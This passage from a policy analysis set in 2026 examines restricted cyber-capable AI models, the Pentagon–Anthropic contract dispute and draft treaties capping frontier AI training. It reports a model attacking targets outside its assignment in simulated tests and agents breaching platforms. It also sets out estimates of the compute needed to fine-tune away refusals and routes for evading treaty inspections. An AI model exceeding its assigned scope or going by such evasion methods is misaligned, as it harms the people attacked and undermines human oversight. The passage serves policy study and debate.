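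A ban on uncontrolled release would not have prevented any of this, because the NSA meant to keep the tool under control and someone stole it. Capabilities can also spread when an agency uses them. Symantec, a security company, reported in 2019 that a Chinese group had been using versions of other NSA-linked tools since March 2016, a year before the Shadow Brokers published them. Symantec thought the group might have seen the tools used in an attack and copied them.

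A stolen AI model would be harder to deal with than EternalBlue was. Microsoft could patch the one flaw that EternalBlue used, but whoever stole a model could use it to look for new flaws after every patch.

### Who received Claude Mythos and GPT-6 Astra

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it was restricting access to its Claude Mythos Preview model because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*, 2026). It gave the model to more than 40 companies and organisations to test and strengthen their own systems (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). The NSA was among the users, but the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian government networks and infrastructure, was not.

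DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*, reported in mid-June that CISA had received the model about a week earlier, still without clear guidance from the White House. The agency that also spies abroad had the model roughly two months before CISA, whose role is purely defensive. The delay may not have been deliberate. The government had been cutting CISA's capacity for a year, and Axios could not establish whether turmoil at the agency had slowed its request.

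Reports differ on what the NSA did with Mythos. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*, the *Financial Times* reported that the agency used the model in offensive cyber operations and that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers there to adapt it. It was unclear whether the engineers took part in live operations. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) summarises a more cautious account from the *New York Times*, in which the NSA used Mythos experimentally, to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well it could identify weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. Both accounts rely on unnamed people, but both describe the NSA using the model on foreign networks, and looking for weaknesses in an adversary's network is at least preparation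 for entering it.

Anthropic and the Pentagon each exempted the NSA from their own restrictions. Defense One reports that Anthropic, whose limits on military use the Pentagon was disputing, granted the agency carve-outs. The Decoder reports that the Pentagon's ban on Anthropic did not cover supply to the NSA. The terms of the carve-outs are not public, so outsiders cannot tell what the model would still refuse to do.

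The arrangement was also fragile. In June the Trump administration placed export controls on Anthropic, and some NSA analysts lost access to a newer version, Mythos 5. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (Defense One, 2026) cites a report that the agency's red teams had depended on Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access scheme. The scheme by then included about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. The administration later lifted the restrictions.

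Unauthorised users reached Mythos through an outside contractor despite its restricted release, according to a machine-written summary in the OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026). The summary does not describe any resulting attack, and using a model through someone's account is much less serious than stealing a copy of it. But they gained access within weeks of the announcement, when only a few dozen organisations officially had it.

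OpenAI took a similar approach to GPT-6 Astra in September. It classed the model as "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in its safety framework. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI limited the full capabilities to a small group of testers, Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* cites OpenAI's policy of halting development of such a model until the company has specified adequate safeguards. For Astra, OpenAI decided that its safeguards were sufficient and released the model.

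Britain's AI Security Institute tested an early version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In 29 per cent of simulated runs, the model attacked targets outside its assignment, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Under the campaign's wording, a cyber command that had the same version would be in "controlled" possession of it, even though the model might attack targets the command had not assigned.

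Developers frequently give CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses it. Testers need these versions, but once they exist, an agency that wants one for cyber operations does not have to ask a developer to build it from scratch.

### The NSA as judge and customer

The clearest official statement about American use came in August, when the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference, "We want access to all the models". He added that people would always check that the agency's use complied with the law. According to Defense One, he did not say which models the NSA was using, and his assurance concerned surveillance law and internal rules, which do not determine whether an AI system may attack a foreign power grid.

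The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs agencies to make the most advanced models available to national-security staff "without delay" and to ensure that no company can block or disable an AI system their personnel depend on. A red line that relied on developers to build in refusals would conflict with the second requirement wherever a refusal stopped a mission. The memorandum also requires lawful use and controllable systems, but it leaves sensitive matters to a classified annex, so other governments could not know whether the annex limits cyber operations.

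President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), puts the NSA's director in charge of deciding which models have dangerous cyber abilities, using a classified test developed by the NSA and other agencies. Developers can then choose whether to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. However, Breaking Defense (2026) points out that they cannot opt out of the assessment and may never learn its result.

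The NSA probably has more of the expertise needed to judge how dangerous a model is than any other American agency, which is a good reason to give it this role. But the NSA also wants to use the models it judges. The order allows restrictions on what the government does with a model during the 30 days but sets none. It also creates a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to find flaws and distribute repairs, which should help rural hospitals and small banks. However, it does not require the NSA to send the clearinghouse every flaw it finds using a borrowed model.

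The order also directs prosecutors to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers illegally. It cites, among other laws, the main US anti-hacking statute, 18 U.S.C. 1030, which does not prohibit lawfully authorised activity by US intelligence agencies. Other countries have comparable protections for their own services. An intrusion can therefore be an authorised operation in the country that orders it and a serious crime in the country where the computer is.

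Even the campaign's narrower wording would require a change of policy in Washington, because publishing a model's weights is the most obvious form of uncontrolled release. In August the White House told developers that it would leave open-weight models out of the voluntary testing programme. On the same day, its national cyber director called for the world to adopt American open-source AI, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). This position has a commercial and strategic rationale, since Chinese developers already offer capable open models at low cost. But Semafor's *US National Security Agency reportedly using Mythos for hacking* estimates that the best open models are less than a year behind the restricted ones. If that gap holds, anyone will be able to download a model close to the first Mythos in capability by the spring of 2027.

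## The Pentagon and Anthropic: a government rejects a supplier's red lines

In 2026 the US defence department cut Anthropic out of its supply chain because the company would not let the department use its AI model, Claude, for every lawful purpose. Anthropic kept terms that barred the department from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were one company's conditions of sale, but the second closely resembles a red line that campaigners want in an international treaty. The lawsuits that followed made the two sides' emails public, and the emails show a defence ministry's objections in more detail than diplomats usually give.

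### Two limits in a $200 million agreement

The fullest account of the dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin sets out the undisputed facts. American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security customers, on looser terms than the public gets. Its staff could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, and Google, OpenAI and xAI received similar ones.

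The two limits existed only as written terms. Anthropic could not see what the department typed into Claude, and it could not alter the model or switch it off once it was running on military systems. If an officer had broken the terms, the company might never have found out. The department had accepted this arrangement without complaint, and it cleared Anthropic for Top Secret work after eighteen months of vetting, with both limits in force.

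### The demand for all lawful uses

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept a term permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped all but two. From December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft wording by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. On 9 January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every AI services contract.

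Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and shut it out of government work. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry in the name of national defence, to make it supply Claude without limits. The two threats contradict each other, since the first implies that Claude endangers the armed forces and the second that they cannot do without it. Amodei refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

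The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Read literally, the announcement would have barred a shipyard with a military contract from using Claude to write its payroll software. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed such an order. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws. The following morning Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract, writing "I think we are very close here."

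### The case for the department

The department's first argument is that decisions about the conduct of war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the public. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* summarises a brief making this argument, which the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, filed for the government. Voters cannot remove a supplier's chief executive as they can a president. Any right Anthropic has to set limits would also belong to suppliers with worse judgment. If one company may forbid surveillance, another may forbid the defence of an ally it dislikes, and an army with a dozen AI suppliers would have to check its plans against a dozen sets of terms.

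The department's other argument is about reliability. By Michael's account, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, and Lin describes it as an offer, but no commander facing a missile attack would want to phone a supplier first. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had asked another supplier about Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to that use, and nobody at Anthropic tried to stop it.

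The reliability argument is stronger against the refusals that developers train into a model than against contract terms. In an emergency, a soldier can ignore a contract term and leave the legal dispute for later, but can do little if a model refuses to answer. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public-health agency, who were using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Judge Gregory Katsas, who later ruled for the department, wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

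The department's remedy did not fit this danger well, because accepting "all lawful uses" would have changed the contract but not the model. The government told Lin it feared Anthropic might secretly alter Claude regardless of the department's contractual rights, so by its own account a signature on 27 February would not have removed the risk. The department also tests each new model before using it, but testers cannot try every request that a war might produce, so some of the worry remains whichever company supplies the model.

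### The case for Anthropic

Amodei made a technical argument about autonomous weapons, telling the department that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. In an email of 15 January he wrote that Anthropic had based the proposed limits on its knowledge of how its models fail, and that it was not second-guessing the department's expertise in running operations. A developer knows things about its model that a customer may not discover in testing.

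Anthropic argued that its model was not fit for autonomous weapons, without claiming to know more about weapons than the Pentagon. That argument supports a delay better than a permanent ban, because it weakens as models improve. The department could also answer that it has its own procedure for testing autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, and that its officers are the ones who will die if a weapon fails.

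On surveillance, Amodei wrote that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible" in ways that existing law did not foresee. This objection does not depend on the model's reliability. A better model would make mass surveillance easier, so the limit matters more as the technology advances.

Anthropic's best answer to the charge that it wanted a veto is that it repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. A company that is willing to leave can withhold its own product, but it cannot stop an army from acting. This answer would be weaker if no other product were as good. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), citing CNBC, reports that the military kept using Anthropic's models in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed, which suggests they were not easy to replace at short notice.

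### How two courts reached different results

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, one for each law. In California, a judge suspended the government's measures on 26 March but left the department free to stop using Claude or change supplier (Lin, 2026). The Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation. The court compared a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judges managing the department's AI supply during a war, according to Clearinghouse's case history, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

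Lin's final ruling came on 27 August and concerned 10 U.S.C. 3252, which defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" or otherwise subvert a national-security system. Congress passed the law in 2010 to deal with hidden flaws and malicious code. Lin held that a supplier that openly insists on contract terms is not an adversary planning sabotage. The government had stopped claiming that Anthropic had a secret way into its deployed models, and conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect.

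She also found that Hegseth had skipped the law's safeguards. He had to consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but his letters did not discuss any. The department's regulations require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating the contract. She ruled that the government had breached the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had given the company no fair chance to respond beforehand.

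The D.C. Circuit decided the other case on 25 September, by two votes to one. It concerned 41 U.S.C. 4713, part of a 2018 law on federal purchasing. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that its definition of supply chain risk is broader, covering the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority took "manipulate" in the neutral sense of "arrange, operate, or control", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On this reading, Anthropic manipulates Claude whenever it trains it to refuse a task. Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao accepted that the company's intentions might be noble but held that what matters under the law is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as Associated Press' *Federal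 Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes them.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), she thought the 2018 law requires malicious intent, as the 2010 law does. In Clearinghouse's summary, she argues that Anthropic *did* fall within the definition, but the writer apparently left out a "not". There are good arguments for her reading. "Otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage. The majority's reading also makes every major developer a potential risk, because they all train their models to refuse some tasks.

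| | Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| Who may pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Bad intent | Required | Not required |
| Department's skipped procedures | Serious errors | Harmless errors |
| Why the department acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |

The two laws are worded differently, which explains why the courts could block one designation and leave the other in place. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the older law. But the wording does not explain why, in the last two rows, the courts judged much the same events differently.

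Each court is partly right about the department's motive. The department demanded the new term months before the dispute became public, so it had a reason to want Claude out regardless of what Amodei told the newspapers. But that reason does not explain why Hegseth tried to stop every military contractor from dealing with the company. In his memorandum justifying the designation, Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". That is hard to read as a concern about the software.

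Neither court held that a supplier can impose limits on a military that prefers to buy elsewhere. Lin, who ruled almost entirely for Anthropic, wrote that the department may choose whichever AI company it likes.

### Since the rulings

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It said in its petition that the majority gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case. The prediction rests on a small sample of three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings for the executive.

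For now, the department can remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department. Lin's injunction still blocks the wider boycott, so the shipyard can keep its payroll software and other federal agencies can buy from Anthropic.

Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk. He said its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, and asked who was in the department's supply chain "besides weapons developers". Those restrictions would go well beyond the two that Anthropic refused to drop in the talks Lin describes. If Michael meant the terms in dispute, he overstated them, but he may have meant other terms.

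### What does "lawful" exclude?

A promise to use AI only lawfully rules out only what the law prohibits, and American law prohibits little when it comes to autonomous weapons. No statute bans a weapon that finds and attacks people on its own, and Directive 3000.09 allows senior officials to approve one. The law of armed conflict forbids indiscriminate attacks with any weapon. But if the department concluded that a drone could tell a fighting soldier from a surrendering one, it could lawfully send the drone to find and attack soldiers.

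The law on surveillance is stricter, but it has a large gap. The Constitution and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act limit how the government may intercept Americans' calls or demand their records, but agencies can buy much of the same information from data brokers. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that it bought phone-location data and did not believe it needed a warrant.

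An agency could buy the location records of a million phones and a marketing database of names and addresses, then add whatever those people post publicly. In the government's view, none of these steps needs a warrant. A team of analysts could use the material to follow perhaps a few dozen people, but a capable model could identify everyone who attended a particular protest, work out who their friends are and update the list every night. Anthropic was worried about this kind of use, which "all lawful uses" could well permit.

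The department can fairly reply that Congress should close the gap, and that a software company should not do it by contract. The House tried to do so in April 2024, when it passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, but the Senate did not pass the bill. It would have stopped agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a court order to obtain.

### The red lines of October 2024

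The US government had by then written some red lines for its own security services. In October 2024 the Biden administration published a framework for AI in national security, to accompany a presidential memorandum. It told agencies not to use AI to:

- track people solely because they exercise constitutional rights such as free speech;
- infer someone's religion, ethnicity or politics from biometric data alone;
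- make the final decision on a person's immigration status;
- remove the human from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

The framework included other prohibitions but did not ban autonomous weapons. Several of the framework's prohibitions had qualifications that a determined agency could exploit. In the protest example, officials could say they were not tracking people "solely" for speaking freely because they were also looking for violent offenders. Even so, the list shows that an American government could accept prohibitions on its own intelligence work without thinking it had disarmed itself. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, exempts security services from comparable bans on the use of biometric data.

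The framework now offers little protection. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order that had called for the memorandum, and in 2026 he issued his own national-security memorandum on AI, NSPM-11. The 2024 list was policy, which a president can withdraw without Congress, and outsiders had no right to enforce it. A supplier that relied on the list to define "lawful" would have had to renegotiate after one election.

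### What other suppliers accepted

Hegseth told Amodei that other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns. xAI had reportedly accepted the department's standard before Hegseth's deadline, and OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the department's break with Anthropic. OpenAI's published terms let the department use its models for all lawful purposes, but bar the models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. That restriction adds almost nothing to the lawful-use term, because it forbids only what the department's own rules already forbid, and it could restrict less if those rules changed. After public criticism, OpenAI added wording against the intentional surveillance of Americans.

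OpenAI said it would rely on a "safety layer" of technical controls as well as the contract. Amodei called this "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. He was criticizing a competitor that had just taken his customer, but the arrangement is still odd. A safety layer that actually blocked forbidden requests would give OpenAI more power to interrupt a mission than Anthropic ever had, because Anthropic's two limits existed only in a contract. The department may have judged that the layer would seldom block anything it wanted. It may also have objected more to a supplier's public refusal than to the practical effect of the limits.

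Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Their employers had reason to be more careful. Anthropic told Lin that the government's measures, if left fully in place, could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue.

### Limits from Congress

Congress has done little to define what is "lawful". The defence authorisation act it passed in December 2024 states as policy that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decisions requires positive human action. A 2023 bill by Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu would have gone further by denying funds for any nuclear launch by an autonomous system without meaningful human control, but it did not become law.

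In March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the AI Guardrails Act to restrict the department's use of AI for autonomous killing, domestic mass surveillance and nuclear launch. The first two restrictions are Anthropic's limits, but elected politicians would set them in law, which is the form of limit the department says it respects. The Vanguard USA mentions a different Senate bill that deals with incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers. Congress could learn from such reports when something has gone wrong, but they would not forbid any use.

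### A contract dispute as evidence about treaties

The department's stated principle is compatible with an international red line. If the United States joined a treaty banning some military use of AI and Congress wrote the ban into law, a contract for "all lawful uses" would exclude that use without being amended. The same contract already excludes making nerve agent for use in war, because of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Hegseth objected to *who* had set the limits, and he called the concerns behind them understandable. Taken at face value, his position is not evidence that the United States would refuse a treaty.

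The department's conduct suggests the opposite. If it had no wish to use Claude for autonomous killing or mass surveillance, it would have given up little by accepting both limits in an agreement that ran for only two years. It chose to keep its freedom, and lost a supplier it admired. Officials who will not bind themselves for two years will probably hesitate over a treaty that also binds their successors. The same administration proposed non-binding guidelines at the talks on autonomous weapons in November, which fits this reading.

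The dispute supports few broader conclusions. Neither limit concerned biological weapons or loss of control, and Anthropic already allowed the department to use Claude for offensive cyber operations. The dispute also involved only one administration and one company it disliked, whose staff the president called "Leftwing nut jobs". It does not show what China or France would sign, and American policy can change quickly, as the framework of October 2024 shows.

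The D.C. Circuit's ruling matters more for red lines built into the model itself. Many of the proposed bans would require developers to build systems that refuse certain tasks whoever asks. Under the majority's reading of the 2018 law, the department may treat such refusals as a supply chain risk if it reasonably fears that they will interfere with its work. A developer that voluntarily adopted an international red line could lose its military customers for keeping it. Negotiators who want developers to build in these refusals would therefore need each government to require them by law in all models, including those it buys.

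## Proposals to cap frontier AI: whether military computing could be exempt

The Pentagon and Anthropic argued over how an army may use an existing model. Some proposals would instead stop everyone, including armies, from training much more capable ones. Their supporters mainly fear losing control of AI, and they want to limit computing power because inspectors can count chips more easily than they can measure what a model can do. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out a full draft treaty of this kind in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley that believes superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone. Their draft sets the same limits for military and civilian computers but allows lighter inspection of the military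 ones.

### What the draft limits

The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so the draft instead limits the number of arithmetic operations used in training.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval or monitoring |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it in writing, and developers may use only listed techniques |
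| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| More than 10²³ operations of further training on a model older than the agreement | Banned |

These limits are low enough that the ban would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, which Scher and colleagues estimate took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. The draft also restricts research into more efficient training, because the number of operations needed to reach a given ability has been falling by about two-thirds a year.

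Within 120 days, owners would have to place every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s in a facility that inspectors know about. The H100 is a widely used AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would then check what the chips are doing by using cameras, measuring electricity use and rerunning work that the owner has reported. Owners could still use the chips to run existing models.

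This would still let armies use today's models to choose targets or look for software flaws, and modify those models with little computing power. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or word fragment) of training text. Training a model with 100 billion parameters to stop refusing requests might take 100 million tokens. That requires 6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁸ = 6 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than one per cent of the level at which monitoring begins. A cap on training therefore cannot replace red lines on weapons or cyberattacks.

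### What it allows armies

No article of the draft exempts armed forces or intelligence services from the limits. The draft also requires parties to assume that any unauthorised training above the limits is an attempt to build superintelligence, so a defence ministry could not justify such training by its purpose, such as missile defence.

A defence ministry could ask for an exception under Article IV, which lets the coalition's technical body authorise otherwise banned training for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its head considers safe. But the United States and China could each veto an exception, so the Pentagon would need China's consent. It would also have to train its model under international supervision.

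The real concession to armies is in Article VII, on inspections. It lets the technical body vary its methods by site, depending on how likely the site is to do AI work and how sensitive it is for national security. A sensitive site could have more automated checks and admit fewer foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues explain that armies and intelligence agencies "may not want any monitoring of their data centers", but that someone must still verify that these sites do no dangerous AI work. If the technical body cannot get enough assurance, the owner has to switch the chips off. This is much stricter than paragraph 14 of the nuclear safeguards agreement, which lets submarine fuel leave routine inspection altogether.

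The two strongest members would have another way to keep inspectors out. A party that suspects secret work can request a challenge inspection, and the host must open the site within 24 hours of the order. But the order requires consensus in an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China. Read literally, the draft lets either country block an inspection of its own base. It partly compensates by allowing each to spy on the other. As a last resort, a party with credible evidence of a violation may also sabotage or bomb the site. A superpower that blocked an inspection could therefore be attacked on the basis of intelligence reports, without the inspection that might have cleared it.

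### How much an exempt site could do

Suppose negotiators went further than the draft and exempted military sites from the limits. An army has a site with 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training keeps them at 40 per cent of that speed:

- operations per second: 10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁸
- time to reach the ban: 10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁸) = 250,000 seconds, or about 2.9 days

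Scher and colleagues calculate 1.2 days for the same number of chips, because they assume 50 per cent utilisation and less precise arithmetic, which runs faster. In a year the site could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations, more than 120 times the limit.

| Chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Difficulty of finding a hidden site, according to Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | Easy to find |
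| 10,000 | 3 days | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 29 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 9½ months | Hard, especially below this size |

An exemption would make the last column irrelevant, because other governments could know exactly where the site was and still have no right to ask what was being trained there.

Machines of this size already do secret work. El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, simulates nuclear weapons with more than 44,000 chips, each about as fast as an H100 at AI arithmetic. On the assumptions above, it could exceed the limit in about 16 hours. The draft covers every supercomputer, whatever its use. An exemption for "non-AI" military computers would free some of the most powerful machines in the world from the limit, even though it would sound harmless.

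Negotiators might instead allow each state a small quota of exempt chips, as the Chemical Weapons Convention allows a tonne of nerve agent. A hundred chips would take most of a year to complete a training run large enough to be banned. But *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes how a cheat could do forbidden research at a small secret site and then train the resulting model on larger, monitored machines. A state could use an exempt site in the same way, so inspectors would also have to watch for new training methods at civilian sites.

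### Would a state want the exemption?

Scher and colleagues base their draft on a shared danger: they think superintelligence built anywhere would threaten every party, including the builder. A state that secretly keeps nerve agent gains a weapon at little risk to itself, but one that builds an AI system it cannot control may be the first victim. If they are right, a military exemption would allow a state's armed forces to endanger their own country.

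*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that a government gains little by risking the removal of its safeguards to get ahead. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months, so the government may soon lose its lead and still have an unsafe system.

A government can believe that frontier AI is dangerous and still want an exemption for itself, because its officials may fear other countries' systems much more than their own. In an invented example, a government puts the risk of losing control of its own secret project at 5 per cent. It thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that a rival will cheat and come to dominate it, which it considers half as bad as losing control. It weighs 5 against 20 × 0.5 = 10 and decides to build. If the rival reasons in the same way and the true risk is 10 per cent for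 each project, the chance that at least one system escapes control is 1 − 0.9² = 19 per cent, assuming the risks are independent. That is nearly four times the risk each government thought it was accepting.

Some people recommend racing. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) examine a strategy in which the US government would rush to build advanced AI and then control its development worldwide. They draw the strategy from writings by Dario Amodei and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and rate its risks of war and loss of control as high. Barnett and Scher also helped write the draft treaty, so their ratings are not an independent check on it.

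*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that at talks in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Beijing naturally sees any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". By May 2026, however, alarm about Anthropic's Mythos model had led both governments to explore an emergency channel for warning each other, which still falls far short of accepting a cap.

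The argument from shared danger also works less well for smaller accidents, because the harm can fall on somebody else. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that in July 2026 nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and that Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. An army that expected accidents on this scale might accept them because outsiders would suffer most of the harm.

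A government convinced that superintelligence would be uncontrollable has good reason not to build one in secret, but much less reason to admit inspectors. The Pentagon could sincerely accept the cap and still refuse to let Chinese officials into a building where it simulates warheads. The demand for an exemption seems most likely to take the form of such a refusal, which outsiders could not distinguish from cheating.

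### What inspectors could check without seeing the work

Rival armies have accepted inspections before. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors stationed outside certain missile plants could weigh large vehicles as they left and X-ray some of them, but could not go inside. The START I treaty on long-range nuclear weapons led to hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years. But such access depends on politics. Wasil and colleagues record that Russia halted inspections under a later treaty, New START, in August 2022 and suspended its participation six months later, citing Western support for Ukraine.

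Inspectors at a classified data centre could learn a good deal without reading any files:

- They could study the building's design for hidden rooms, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest this, along with cameras to show whether anyone moves or tampers with the chips.
- They could check the cables. Training a model across many chips takes much faster connections than running a finished one, so slow cables would let the army use its models but not train large new ones.
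- They could measure electricity and heat from outside the fence, though this gives only clues about what the chips are doing.
- They could read a meter built into each chip, which would count operations without revealing their content. Aguirre (2023), in *Keep the Future Human*, wants hardware to report such totals directly to an international agency.

None of these methods is proven against a determined state. The cable check relies on the training methods of 2025, and Baker and colleagues warn that developers are getting better at spreading training across many small sites. A government could defeat any meter on today's chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that developing a meter able to withstand secret cheating by a state would take two to five years, and they knew of no significant progress in the year after it appeared.

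El Capitan would be harder still, because weapons simulations also need fast connections. The draft suggests restricting the precision of the computer's arithmetic. AI training works well at low precision, while physics simulations need high precision, so engineers could slow AI work considerably by disabling low-precision arithmetic. The laboratory would then have to convince Chinese inspectors that it could not reverse the change, without letting them examine a computer that holds warhead designs.

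A simpler measure is to house AI chips away from sites that hold other military secrets. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) advises against putting AI data centres in sensitive military facilities, because inspections there are more likely to leak information. An army could put its AI computers off the base, but it might still worry that a sudden rise in activity there would warn a rival of a coming operation.

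*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) favours a rival plan that would avoid much of this difficulty by inspecting only the largest clusters, with inspections designed to protect trade secrets. Governments would find that easier to accept. But if "largest" meant 100,000 chips, a military base with 10,000 chips would escape inspection without any exemption, and could exceed the draft's limit in three days.

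### Withdrawal as an exemption

A state that cannot get an exemption may decide to withdraw from the agreement. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) assumes a cap on computing like the one in the draft treaty and asks how the cap should end. The two sets of terms would leave the army of a withdrawing state in very different positions.

| | Scher and colleagues | Finke |
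|---|---|---|
| Duration | Unlimited | Five years; members then agree on conditions for relaxing the cap, extend it by two years or end it |
| Grounds for leaving | Extraordinary events that threaten the country's supreme interests | Extraordinary events |
| Notice | 12 months | 4 months |
| The state's AI chips | It must give them up or disable them before it leaves | It keeps them |
| Main restraint afterwards | Other states may sabotage or attack its AI projects | Damage to its reputation |

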